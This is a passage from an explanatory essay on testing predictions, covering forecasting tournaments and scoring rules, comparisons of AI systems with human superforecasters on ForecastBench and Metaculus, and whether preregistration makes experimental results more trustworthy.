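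Such questions are hard to write. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes trying to find out whether a new philanthropic project would end the common cold. He asked whether the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. A professional forecaster replied that her answer would be anywhere from 5% to 10%, depending on how she interpreted his ambiguous wording. Even experienced organisers have to discard questions. The forecasting website Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in a contest in early 2026.

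Organisers usually score forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all questions, where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *f*. The penalty is (1 − *f*)² with probability *p* and *f*² otherwise, so the expected score is:

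p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the term (*f* − *p*)², which is zero when *f* equals *p* and positive otherwise. A formula with this property, under which forecasters expect the best score by reporting what they believe, is a *proper scoring rule*. Plain distance from the outcome looks just as reasonable but isn't proper. Here is what a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance can expect under each rule:

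| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected distance from the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the distance rule, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Even specialists can miss this. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. They wrote that the index was proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader pointed out that on a single question it amounts to the distance rule, and the Forecasting Research Institute, where they work, accepted the correction, which did not change the rankings.

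The Brier score also rewards forecasters who can tell likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts imply, and scores 0.21. A second calibrated forecaster, who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, scores 0.09.

The leftover term *p*(1 − *p*) is the penalty that even a perfectly informed forecaster should expect. It is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance, so a Brier score by itself mostly reflects how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise, which would impress nobody. A tournament measures how accurate forecasters are relative to each other on a particular set of questions.

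### Superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament on world politics and economics. Five research teams competed, and IARPA compared them with a control group. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year they picked the most accurate 2% or so, called them *superforecasters* and had them work in teams.

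Picking superforecasters by one year's results is close to picking the coin caller with the best record out of a large crowd. If the superforecasters had only been lucky, they would have dropped back to average on the next year's questions. Most of them stayed near the top, which is the main reason to think that forecasting is a skill.

### ForecastBench

Superforecasters have since become the standard for judging AI forecasters. The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, a continuing contest run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. Earlier tests of AI forecasters used questions that had already resolved, so a model might have seen the answers in training (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025). ForecastBench uses only questions with no known answer when the forecasts are due.

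It releases a new set every two weeks, now with 250 *dataset questions* and 250 *market questions*. A program generates the dataset questions from templates and public data, such as prices of exchange-traded assets, economic statistics, counts of riots and protests, and Wikipedia's lists of records. One example was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular swimming record a month later. For each dataset question, entrants give separate forecasts for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people have already bet on or estimated the answer. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Each type counts for half of the overall score.

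In July 2024, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 questions. The organisers prepared the set ten days before the deadline to give people time, but AI teams received theirs only 24 hours ahead, which made the contest harder to game. The superforecasters' median forecast clearly beat the best AI system, and the leading models did only about as well as the public's median forecast.

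Later AI systems have answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's (lower is better). Superforecasters scored 0.0830 on resolved market questions and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from all forecasters' scores, using models that took part in several rounds to compare one round with another. If the same model does worse in a later round, the questions were probably harder.

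A new system must wait 50 days to join the main leaderboard because the organisers found that they needed about that long to estimate its accuracy reliably. A preliminary leaderboard shows results on dataset questions much sooner, but these early rankings can change within weeks. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April.

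### The July 2026 result

In October 2025, the best AI system had an adjusted score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081, where lower is better. The public's median forecast had fallen from second to 22nd on the leaderboard in a year. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported that the gap between the best AI system and the superforecasters was 0.017 by January 2026, and they expected AI to draw level in November.

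In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also one of the first two to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgment because many concern one-off events.

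"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a difference at least as large in the same direction would occur 41% of the time between equally accurate forecasters. For the xAI and DeepMind entries it was about 0.15. We would also expect p-values like these if there were a modest real difference but too few questions to detect it. The institute acknowledged that the uncertainty ranges overlapped and that the results fitted parity better than AI superiority. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December.

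Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing constantly improving machines with a single human effort from two years earlier. The age of the human forecasts is not a problem in itself, since the organisers scored them against what happened. But the superforecasters and the latest systems have no questions in common, so the whole comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. The adjustment did well in the institute's simulations, where its rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, against 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. However, with every round it has to cover a longer gap between the 2024 human forecasts and the newest systems.

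Good Judgment's complaint about working conditions seems stronger. The superforecasters answered a large batch of questions under time pressure, mostly alone, with about eight people on each question. The company normally assigns at least 16, who discuss the question and update their forecasts as news arrives. So the July result compares AI with good human forecasters working in a hurry, and a well-organised team might still do better.

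AI systems also have an advantage because hundreds of them have entered, some repeatedly, while the superforecasters entered only once. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

### Do the systems forecast, or read the price?

ForecastBench's main contest shows entrants the market's probability for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had largely copied these probabilities. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Cassi's system makes its own forecast first, but if that differs much from the market's probability, a language model reviews the forecast and can change it. This step improved the system's score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters also saw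 the market's probabilities, and one explained a forecast by writing that the market's 36% was "about right".

A forecaster who copies a market price still makes a genuine prediction, but the skill behind it belongs to the traders. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), published under a pseudonym in August 2026, tested whether any of 527 entrants, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, had improved on the market price. After correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

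Two entrants beat the market if one ignores the correction, Cassi's system by 0.022 Brier points (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus thinks it fair to look at these two alone because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That reason holds for the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose as the benchmark before any question resolved. It is weaker for Cassi, whose system attracted attention after it had come top on many of the same questions.

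The test was also slightly harder for entrants than it sounds, because it compared their forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while they saw a price from ten days earlier. The older prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer ones 0.0767 (lower is better), so an entrant who copied the older price would have scored worse than the market. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than even the older prices.

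Dominus also compared runs in which ForecastBench's own models were and weren't given the market price. Their median score on the Brier Index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9. These models had no web access, so specialised systems that can search the news should do better than they did without the price. Still, a high score on market questions can come mostly from the price, and outsiders can't tell how much of it does when entrants don't publish their methods.

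### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a separate contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It also selects the bot team using questions that the professionals don't answer, so that a lucky streak that earns a bot its place doesn't also count in the final comparison.

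*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question in all six contests. Zero means a tie, and negative scores mean the professionals won.

| Contest | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
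| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%.

The bots fell further behind in the first half of 2025, while ForecastBench's trend showed AI steadily catching up. One possible reason for the difference is that Metaculus writes its questions by hand and includes numerical and multiple-choice ones, while ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions and generates half of them from data series. The results of the 2026 contests are much more consistent with the parity claim. In the latest one, the professionals' tiny lead (p = 0.935) is no evidence that they were better, although four of the ten individually beat every bot.

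People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows bots in first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August, before the summer season had finished. Partway through that season, only two of the humans who had made the top ten in spring were in the top ten again. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

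### How many questions a comparison needs

That much turnover is normal in a contest with only fifty questions. Suppose one forecaster says 60% and another says 75%. If the event happens, the second scores about 0.10 Brier points better, and if it doesn't, about 0.20 worse. A real difference in skill between good forecasters might be only 0.01, so it takes many questions for the luck to average out.

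Let the difference between two forecasters' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√*n*. A gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so an average gap of 0.01 reaches the threshold when:

n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 860

Even then, the contest would detect the gap only about half of the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about twice as many questions.

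| True gap in Brier points | Questions for the expected gap to reach the threshold | Questions for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 220 | 440 |
| 0.017 | 300 | 610 |
| 0.01 | 860 | 1,760 |
| 0.005 | 3,460 | 7,060 |

Halving the gap between two forecasters' scores quadruples the number of questions needed to tell who is ahead, so the comparison becomes much harder as AI systems approach the level of the best humans. Comparing forecasters who mostly agree takes fewer questions, because their scores seldom differ by much on any one question. This is why the superforecasters' lead of 0.017 over the market could pass the uncorrected test with only 57 resolved questions.

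The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If the whole stock market crashes, fifty questions about different share prices are closer to one question than to fifty independent ones. If questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, each question is worth 1/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 36%, of an independent one. The number of questions needed then rises from 860 to about 2,400.

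Metaculus's professional forecasters and bots answered only 99 questions in common in spring 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to +2.37, which is consistent with either a noticeable human advantage or a small AI one.

### Where tournaments run out

ForecastBench can collect ten-year forecasts today, but it can't finish scoring them until the mid-2030s. Alexander's question about the common cold can't be scored until 2040. Two AI systems estimated the probability at 7% and 8.8%, close to the human forecaster's range. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on similar evidence and made the same mistake.

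In the meantime, people have to assume that skill on short questions carries over to long or unusual ones. Forecasts of AI progress give reason to worry about that assumption. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. One of his examples is that, in the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A single example proves little, since 5% events should happen one time in twenty. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had done better.

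Forecasts of rare events are hard to test even when the deadline is short. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a nuclear attack in a given year at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. If no attack happens, their Brier scores for the year differ by less than a millionth. Ruling out the higher figure with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent years without an attack. An organiser could pool thousands of different unlikely events, but this would measure a forecaster's average performance across them, which might be a poor guide to their accuracy on nuclear war.

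Some questions have no resolution rule. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of how mass immigration will affect Western society over many decades. People could agree on all the statistics and still disagree about the answer. A forecaster can predict particular statistics instead, but someone then has to decide whether those statistics capture the original question.

Forecasting tournaments can only partly test conditional forecasts. Suppose forecasters estimate the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score the forecasts. Even if they win and the market crashes, the outcome doesn't show whether their victory caused the crash, because a weak economy might have caused both. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary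 ones. It is now using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs.

### Scoring without an outcome

When the outcome will come too late, organisers can score forecasters against each other's forecasts. In *reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same questions separately. Each person also predicts the other group's median answer and is scored on how close they get. People who expect the other group to work hard and reason well should try to work out the true probability, because that is what they expect the others to answer.

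ForecastBench's original design used a simpler method for market questions that had not yet resolved. The organisers scored each forecast by its squared distance from the latest crowd forecast, reasoning that crowds tend to approach the right answer as the deadline nears. Once a question resolved, they replaced this score with one based on the actual outcome.

When no outcome will settle the question, the incentive for honesty depends on what forecasters believe about each other. A forecaster might think an event has a 40% chance but expect the other group's median to be 5%. Under the Brier score, reporting 5% instead of 40% would raise the forecaster's expected penalty by (0.40 − 0.05)², or about 0.12. If the reciprocal score is the squared distance from the other group's median, reporting 40% instead of 5% raises the expected penalty by the same amount. The rule therefore penalizes people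 who have noticed something that everyone else has missed. Forecasters could also all earn excellent scores by reporting the same well-known published figure, without thinking about the question.

Forecasts can be checked for logical consistency without relying on other people. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and a human landing on Mars by 2030 can't be more likely than one by 2035. In 2023, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proposed using such checks on AI systems whose answers people can't grade. ForecastBench's original question sets made these checks possible, because half of the questions for AI systems asked for the probability of every combination of outcomes for two events.

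A failed consistency check proves that something is wrong with the forecasts. If a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the two Brier penalties add up to 0.52 whatever happens, while answering 50% to both would give 0.50. Passing is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are good. A program that answers 50% to every question, and 25% to each of the four combinations of two questions, passes ForecastBench's version of the check perfectly while using no information about the world. Two systems can also give 7% and 70% for the same event, each with a perfectly consistent set of other forecasts, and consistency checks can't show which is closer to the truth.

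## Does preregistration make experimental results more trustworthy?

Unlike a CASP entrant or a forecaster, an experimenter usually makes the prediction, collects the data, chooses the analysis and writes up the result, so the data can't be hidden from them for long. Preregistration is meant to stop the experimenter from choosing a hypothesis or an analysis to suit the data after seeing it.

### One experiment, many possible results

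Researchers usually call a result *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Someone who runs a single test for an effect that doesn't exist therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. With five independent tests, the chance of no false positives is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one is about 23%.

| Independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist | Chance of at least one false positive |
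|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Different analyses of the same data tend to give similar results, so their combined risk is lower than in the table. But even a simple study involves many choices. In 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated a psychologist who could choose between two outcome measures, add more participants, adjust for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions. Maziarz reports in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that combining these options raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%.

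Methodologists call such choices *researcher degrees of freedom*. Trying different ones until a result is significant is *p-hacking*, and presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first is *HARKing* (hypothesizing after the results are known). Researchers can do either without meaning to. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken imagined a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a maths problem about healthcare and Republicans to do better on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, or only on the harder problems, the researcher can easily think of a reason to expect it there. The researcher may run only one test, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.

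In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat 100 published studies. The originals had produced 97 significant results and the repeats produced 36. Journals add to the problem by preferring positive results. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. At those rates, if half of all trials were positive, about two thirds of the published ones would be positive.

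### What each kind of registration fixes

Clinical-trial registries are the oldest of the three main forms. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000. Researchers enter a trial's design, who can take part, and its *primary outcome*, the one measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. If they later measure twenty things and promote whichever one improved, the mismatch with the entry will be visible. The entry also shows that the trial existed, even if nobody publishes the results.

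Psychologists and economists more often file a dated plan on a general registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted. The plan lists their hypotheses, sample size, rules for excluding participants and statistical tests. The registry stores a copy that they can't alter. They then collect the data and link the eventual article to the plan. A reader who compares the two can catch changes to the hypothesis or analysis, but only if the plan was specific. Nobody has to approve the plan or publish the results. Ensinck and Lakens estimated that close to half of the preregistrations on the OSF had not led to a publication, often because the researchers had found no clear positive result.

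In a *Registered Report*, researchers send a journal their question and methods before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and the journal then promises to publish the study however it turns out. Once the study is done, the reviewers check that the researchers did what they had promised. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) explain that if journals prefer certain results, an ambitious researcher does better by running many small studies and reporting the most persuasive than by running one large study that might be inconclusive. Registered Reports remove this incentive because the journal commits to publishing before anyone knows the results.

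| | What it fixes in advance | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registry | That the trial exists, and its main outcome | Most of the statistical analysis |
| Dated plan | Hypotheses and analysis, in as much detail as the authors give | Whether anyone checks, and whether the study appears |
| Registered Report | All of that, plus the journal's decision to publish | Which question and design the authors propose |

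Registered Reports were proposed in 2012, but Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, found a forerunner in the *European Journal of Parapsychology*. In the mid-1970s, the journal began reviewing some studies before their data were collected. Over seventeen years, these registered studies had a lower rate of positive results than the others. If telepathy doesn't exist, every positive result in the journal is false, so this is an unusually direct comparison of false positive rates with and without registration.

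### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all of the later ones had.

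| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The success rate fell from 57% to 8%. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0005), but registration isn't the only possible cause.

The best evidence for registration is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a measure related to heart disease that they had not chosen as their main outcome. If they had been free to pick the main outcome at the end, they could have claimed success in nearly half of these trials, which is not far from the earlier rate. In 7 of the 30 earlier papers, the researchers never said which outcome was the main one.

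Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some rival explanations. For example, the later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, because about 60% of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo. It is harder to dismiss two other changes: ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left a new drug less room to help, and the institute had become much more involved in running the trials. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000.

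Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was on the registry before publication, which could be years after the trial started. Their list shows that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000. Maziarz adds that researchers were not asked to list a primary outcome in the registry's early years. Registration alone may therefore have had less effect than the general tightening of standards that came with it, such as journals' new rules on how to report trials.

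In their tables, 16 of the earlier trials but only 4 of the later ones had a main outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which is easier to improve than survival. The move to harder outcomes doesn't explain the drop, though, because among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

### Registered Reports against ordinary papers

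Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the 71 Registered Reports that psychologists had published by late 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in the paper found support in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

The obvious objection is that the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Many of the Registered Reports were attempts to repeat earlier findings, and people often do that because they doubt them. A short calculation shows how much this could explain. If a fraction *t* of the hypotheses are true, and a study detects a true effect with probability *p* (its *statistical power*), then the expected share of positive results at the 5% level is:

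positive share = t × p + (1 − t) × 0.05

If half the hypotheses are true and the power is 80%, 42.5% of results would be positive, close to the figure for Registered Reports. If 80% of hypotheses are true, the share rises only to 65%. To reach 96% without any selective reporting, about 96% of hypotheses would have to be true even if the studies never missed a real effect. Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, reports that Scheel and her colleagues made the same argument and that existing research contradicts both assumptions this would require. More cautious hypotheses may account for some of the gap, but the 96% can't accurately reflect everything psychologists tested.

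The evidence for ordinary preregistration, without a journal's promise to publish, is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2024) lists two other comparisons in psychology, but both grouped Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies.

| Comparison | Positive results with preregistration | Positive results without |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues (Registered Reports only) | 44% | 96% |
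| Toth and colleagues (both kinds) | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz (both kinds) | 64% | 79% |

The figures for studies without preregistration range from 66% to 96%, so the three teams must have sampled or counted quite differently, and the rows aren't comparable. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues examined 15,992 test results from randomised experiments and concluded that preregistration can reduce p-hacking if it includes a sufficiently detailed analysis plan. The benefit seems to come from the detail of the plan and from the journal's commitment, and a date stamp by itself may add very little.

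*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The researchers judged the Registered Reports to be much more rigorous and no less novel or creative.

### Do researchers keep to their plans?

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked all the articles that earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. These 23 articles came with 38 plans. The team set 11 plans aside, either because the final version was unclear or because the plan lacked something basic, such as a sample size or a statistical analysis.

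Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans in every respect that the team checked, and one more disclosed every change. In the other 24, the authors changed something without fully disclosing it. Undisclosed changes most often affected the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies). The team gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague, so the true number of changes may have been higher.

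Many of the changes were innocent. One group planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake and said so. Another excluded four participants who had clearly misunderstood the task, although the plan had no rule for such cases. The group explained this and reported that including the four made no difference to the results. A change like that doesn't mislead readers. But when readers don't know about an exclusion, they can't tell whether the result depends on it, and the badge will probably make them less suspicious.

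More recent checks have not been much more encouraging. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four articles, 28% of the sample, had followed their plans or disclosed every change. Van den Akker and colleagues found that about half of the preregistered psychology studies they examined did not report all of their preregistered hypotheses.

### A retraction over preregistration

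In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published a study that appeared to provide strong evidence for preregistration. Laboratories at four American universities had spent six years discovering 16 new effects in social psychology and repeating each other's experiments. The team reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and credited this to large samples, preregistration and other careful practices. UC Santa Barbara, one of the four, announced that best practices could make results highly replicable.

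Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer soon objected that the study's design couldn't support a causal claim. In an early version of their critique, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), they pointed out that no laboratories had worked without the careful practices, so nobody could say what the replication rate would have been otherwise.

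*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* also showed, from the project's own files on the OSF, that the team had originally planned to test a different and much stranger hypothesis, that merely studying an effect might cause it to shrink. The data did not support this hypothesis. The published article did not explain it, left most of the null results to a supplement, and concentrated on replicability. The article also stated, incorrectly, that the team had preregistered its analyses of replicability.

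*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice cited the missing preregistration, the misstatement of what the study was meant to test, and the choice of measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". The article's authors included the head of the Center for Open Science, which runs the OSF. Jessica Hullman, a reviewer in the investigation, writes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that she looked for the preregistrations the article claimed for its pilot studies and found only a handful. In a comment on her post, Gelman wrote that journals would retract huge numbers of papers if they applied the same standard to everyone.

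Without the dated public record of the original plan, nobody could have proved that the hypothesis had changed. But the record made no difference until two critics read it. Reviewers had asked about the pilot studies before publication, and the journal had accepted the paper anyway. The retraction doesn't show that the 16 effects were false, or that careful practices don't help.

### What preregistration is supposed to do

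Choi accepts that the evidence is mixed but argues that there are reasons to support preregistration in the meantime. Philosophers who think that prediction counts for more than accommodation disagree about why, but Choi argues that they should all want preregistration. Those who believe that accommodated data give a theory no support need a way to detect accommodation passed off as prediction. For those who follow Maher and see prediction as a sign of a reliable method, registries preserve the method's failures as well as its successes, so readers can judge its whole record.

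Lange cares about whether a theory's claims belong together, and Choi connects this to preregistration with an example about coin flips. A paper reports 20 flips that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, but the registered plan was for 35. The full sequence looked random until the authors dropped 15 flips. For Worrall, the preregistration record helps to show whether theorists set an adjustable number by theoretical argument or by looking at the data. All of these arguments depend on researchers following their plans, or at least on someone noticing when they don't.

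Deborah Mayo and the psychologist Daniël Lakens give a single reason for preregistration, *severity*. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. Twenty attempts at the 5% level are a poor test, because a false hypothesis has up to a 64% chance of passing at least one. Lakens argues that preregistration lets other people judge how severe a test was. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, agrees, and adds that searching through data is harmless when the test stays severe. If police compare DNA from a crime scene with a database of a million people, and the chance of a false match is one in a billion for each person, the chance of any false match is only about 0.1%. A match is therefore excellent evidence, even though the police didn't name the suspect in advance.

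Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, attacks this reasoning in two ways. He first argues that Popper, whom Lakens cites in support, meant something else by severity:

severity = P(evidence | hypothesis and background knowledge) / P(evidence | background knowledge)

If a theory gives a result a 90% chance and background knowledge alone gives it 10%, the severity of the test is 9, the ratio of the two. The formula doesn't include when the researcher thought of the hypothesis or how they selected it. Popper expected other scientists to correct for an individual's bias by criticising the theory in public.

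This seems right about Popper's formula, but applying the formula still requires an accurate description of the evidence. Suppose a hypothesis guarantees a significant result and background knowledge gives that result only the usual 5% chance. The severity is then 1/0.05, or 20. If the researcher tried 20 independent outcomes and reported only the one that worked, the evidence is that at least one of the 20 was significant. Background knowledge gives this a 64% chance, so the severity can't exceed 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Other scientists can't make this correction if the paper omits the other 19 outcomes.

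Rubin's second argument is about plans that allow changes, as most do. If researchers may adjust an analysis when the sample gives them a good reason, they will make an unknown number of adjustments over many repetitions of the study. This will raise the false-positive rate by an unknown amount, and readers will be no better able to judge severity than if there had been no plan. Lakens replies that some changes improve a study, for example when the data violate an assumption of the planned test. Rubin is probably right that nobody can calculate the error rate of a flexible procedure, but readers who have the plan can ask for the planned analysis too and compare it with the one the authors preferred. The researchers who dropped four participants had already made this comparison possible by also reporting the results with those participants included.

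Aba Szollosi and colleagues have a more basic complaint, that preregistration distracts psychologists from how weak their theories are. Many theories in the field predict only that one group will score higher than another. If the groups differ at all, a guess about the direction will be right half of the time, even if it was preregistered. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* similarly argues that every finding in psychology could be replicable and the findings could still be unconnected facts. Preregistration can show that a prediction was made in advance, but it doesn't make the prediction harder to get right. CASP avoids this problem because a protein model specifies the positions of hundreds of atoms.

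### Plans written with the answer in mind

Maziarz thinks that even if every researcher wrote a perfect plan and followed it exactly, the literature would still be full of contradictory results, because small changes in design often change the outcome and experienced researchers have a good idea of what each change will do. For example, a company testing an old allergy drug could compare it with a sugar pill or with a substance that, like the drug, causes a dry mouth. Patients who notice a side effect may guess that they are getting the real medicine and report feeling better, so the sugar pill will usually make the drug look more effective. The company could choose the sugar pill for this reason and still register its plan in complete detail.

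Maziarz calls this *pre-hacking*. He worries mainly about whole fields in which journals reward results that differ from earlier ones and each team registers a slightly different design in the hope of finding something new. Even without such a strategy, if 20 teams test an effect that doesn't exist, we should expect one of them to report a significant result. A registry helps if readers use it to find the other 19 studies, but Maziarz thinks this won't be enough when the designs differ.

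A worse abuse is to register a plan after seeing the results, which Yuki Yamada in 2018 called PARKing (preregistering after the results are known). The scientist in Douglas and Magnus does the same thing when she secretly runs her experiment before announcing a prediction. Replication is a partial safeguard in laboratory psychology, because a lucky result will usually disappear when another researcher repeats the study with new participants.

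### When another trial costs almost nothing

Researchers now run many behavioural experiments on language models. Some use the models as cheap substitutes for people, and others want to know how AI agents will negotiate or make purchases. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that the places where AI researchers publish do not require preregistration, although the NeurIPS conference held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021.

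Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much freedom such experiments give researchers. Her example is *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen (the anchor). The usual index of anchoring divides the difference between two groups' average estimates by the difference between their anchors. If people who first see 20 estimate 38 on average, and people who first see 100 estimate 70, the index is 32/80, or 0.4. For people, it is typically between 0.3 and 0.6.

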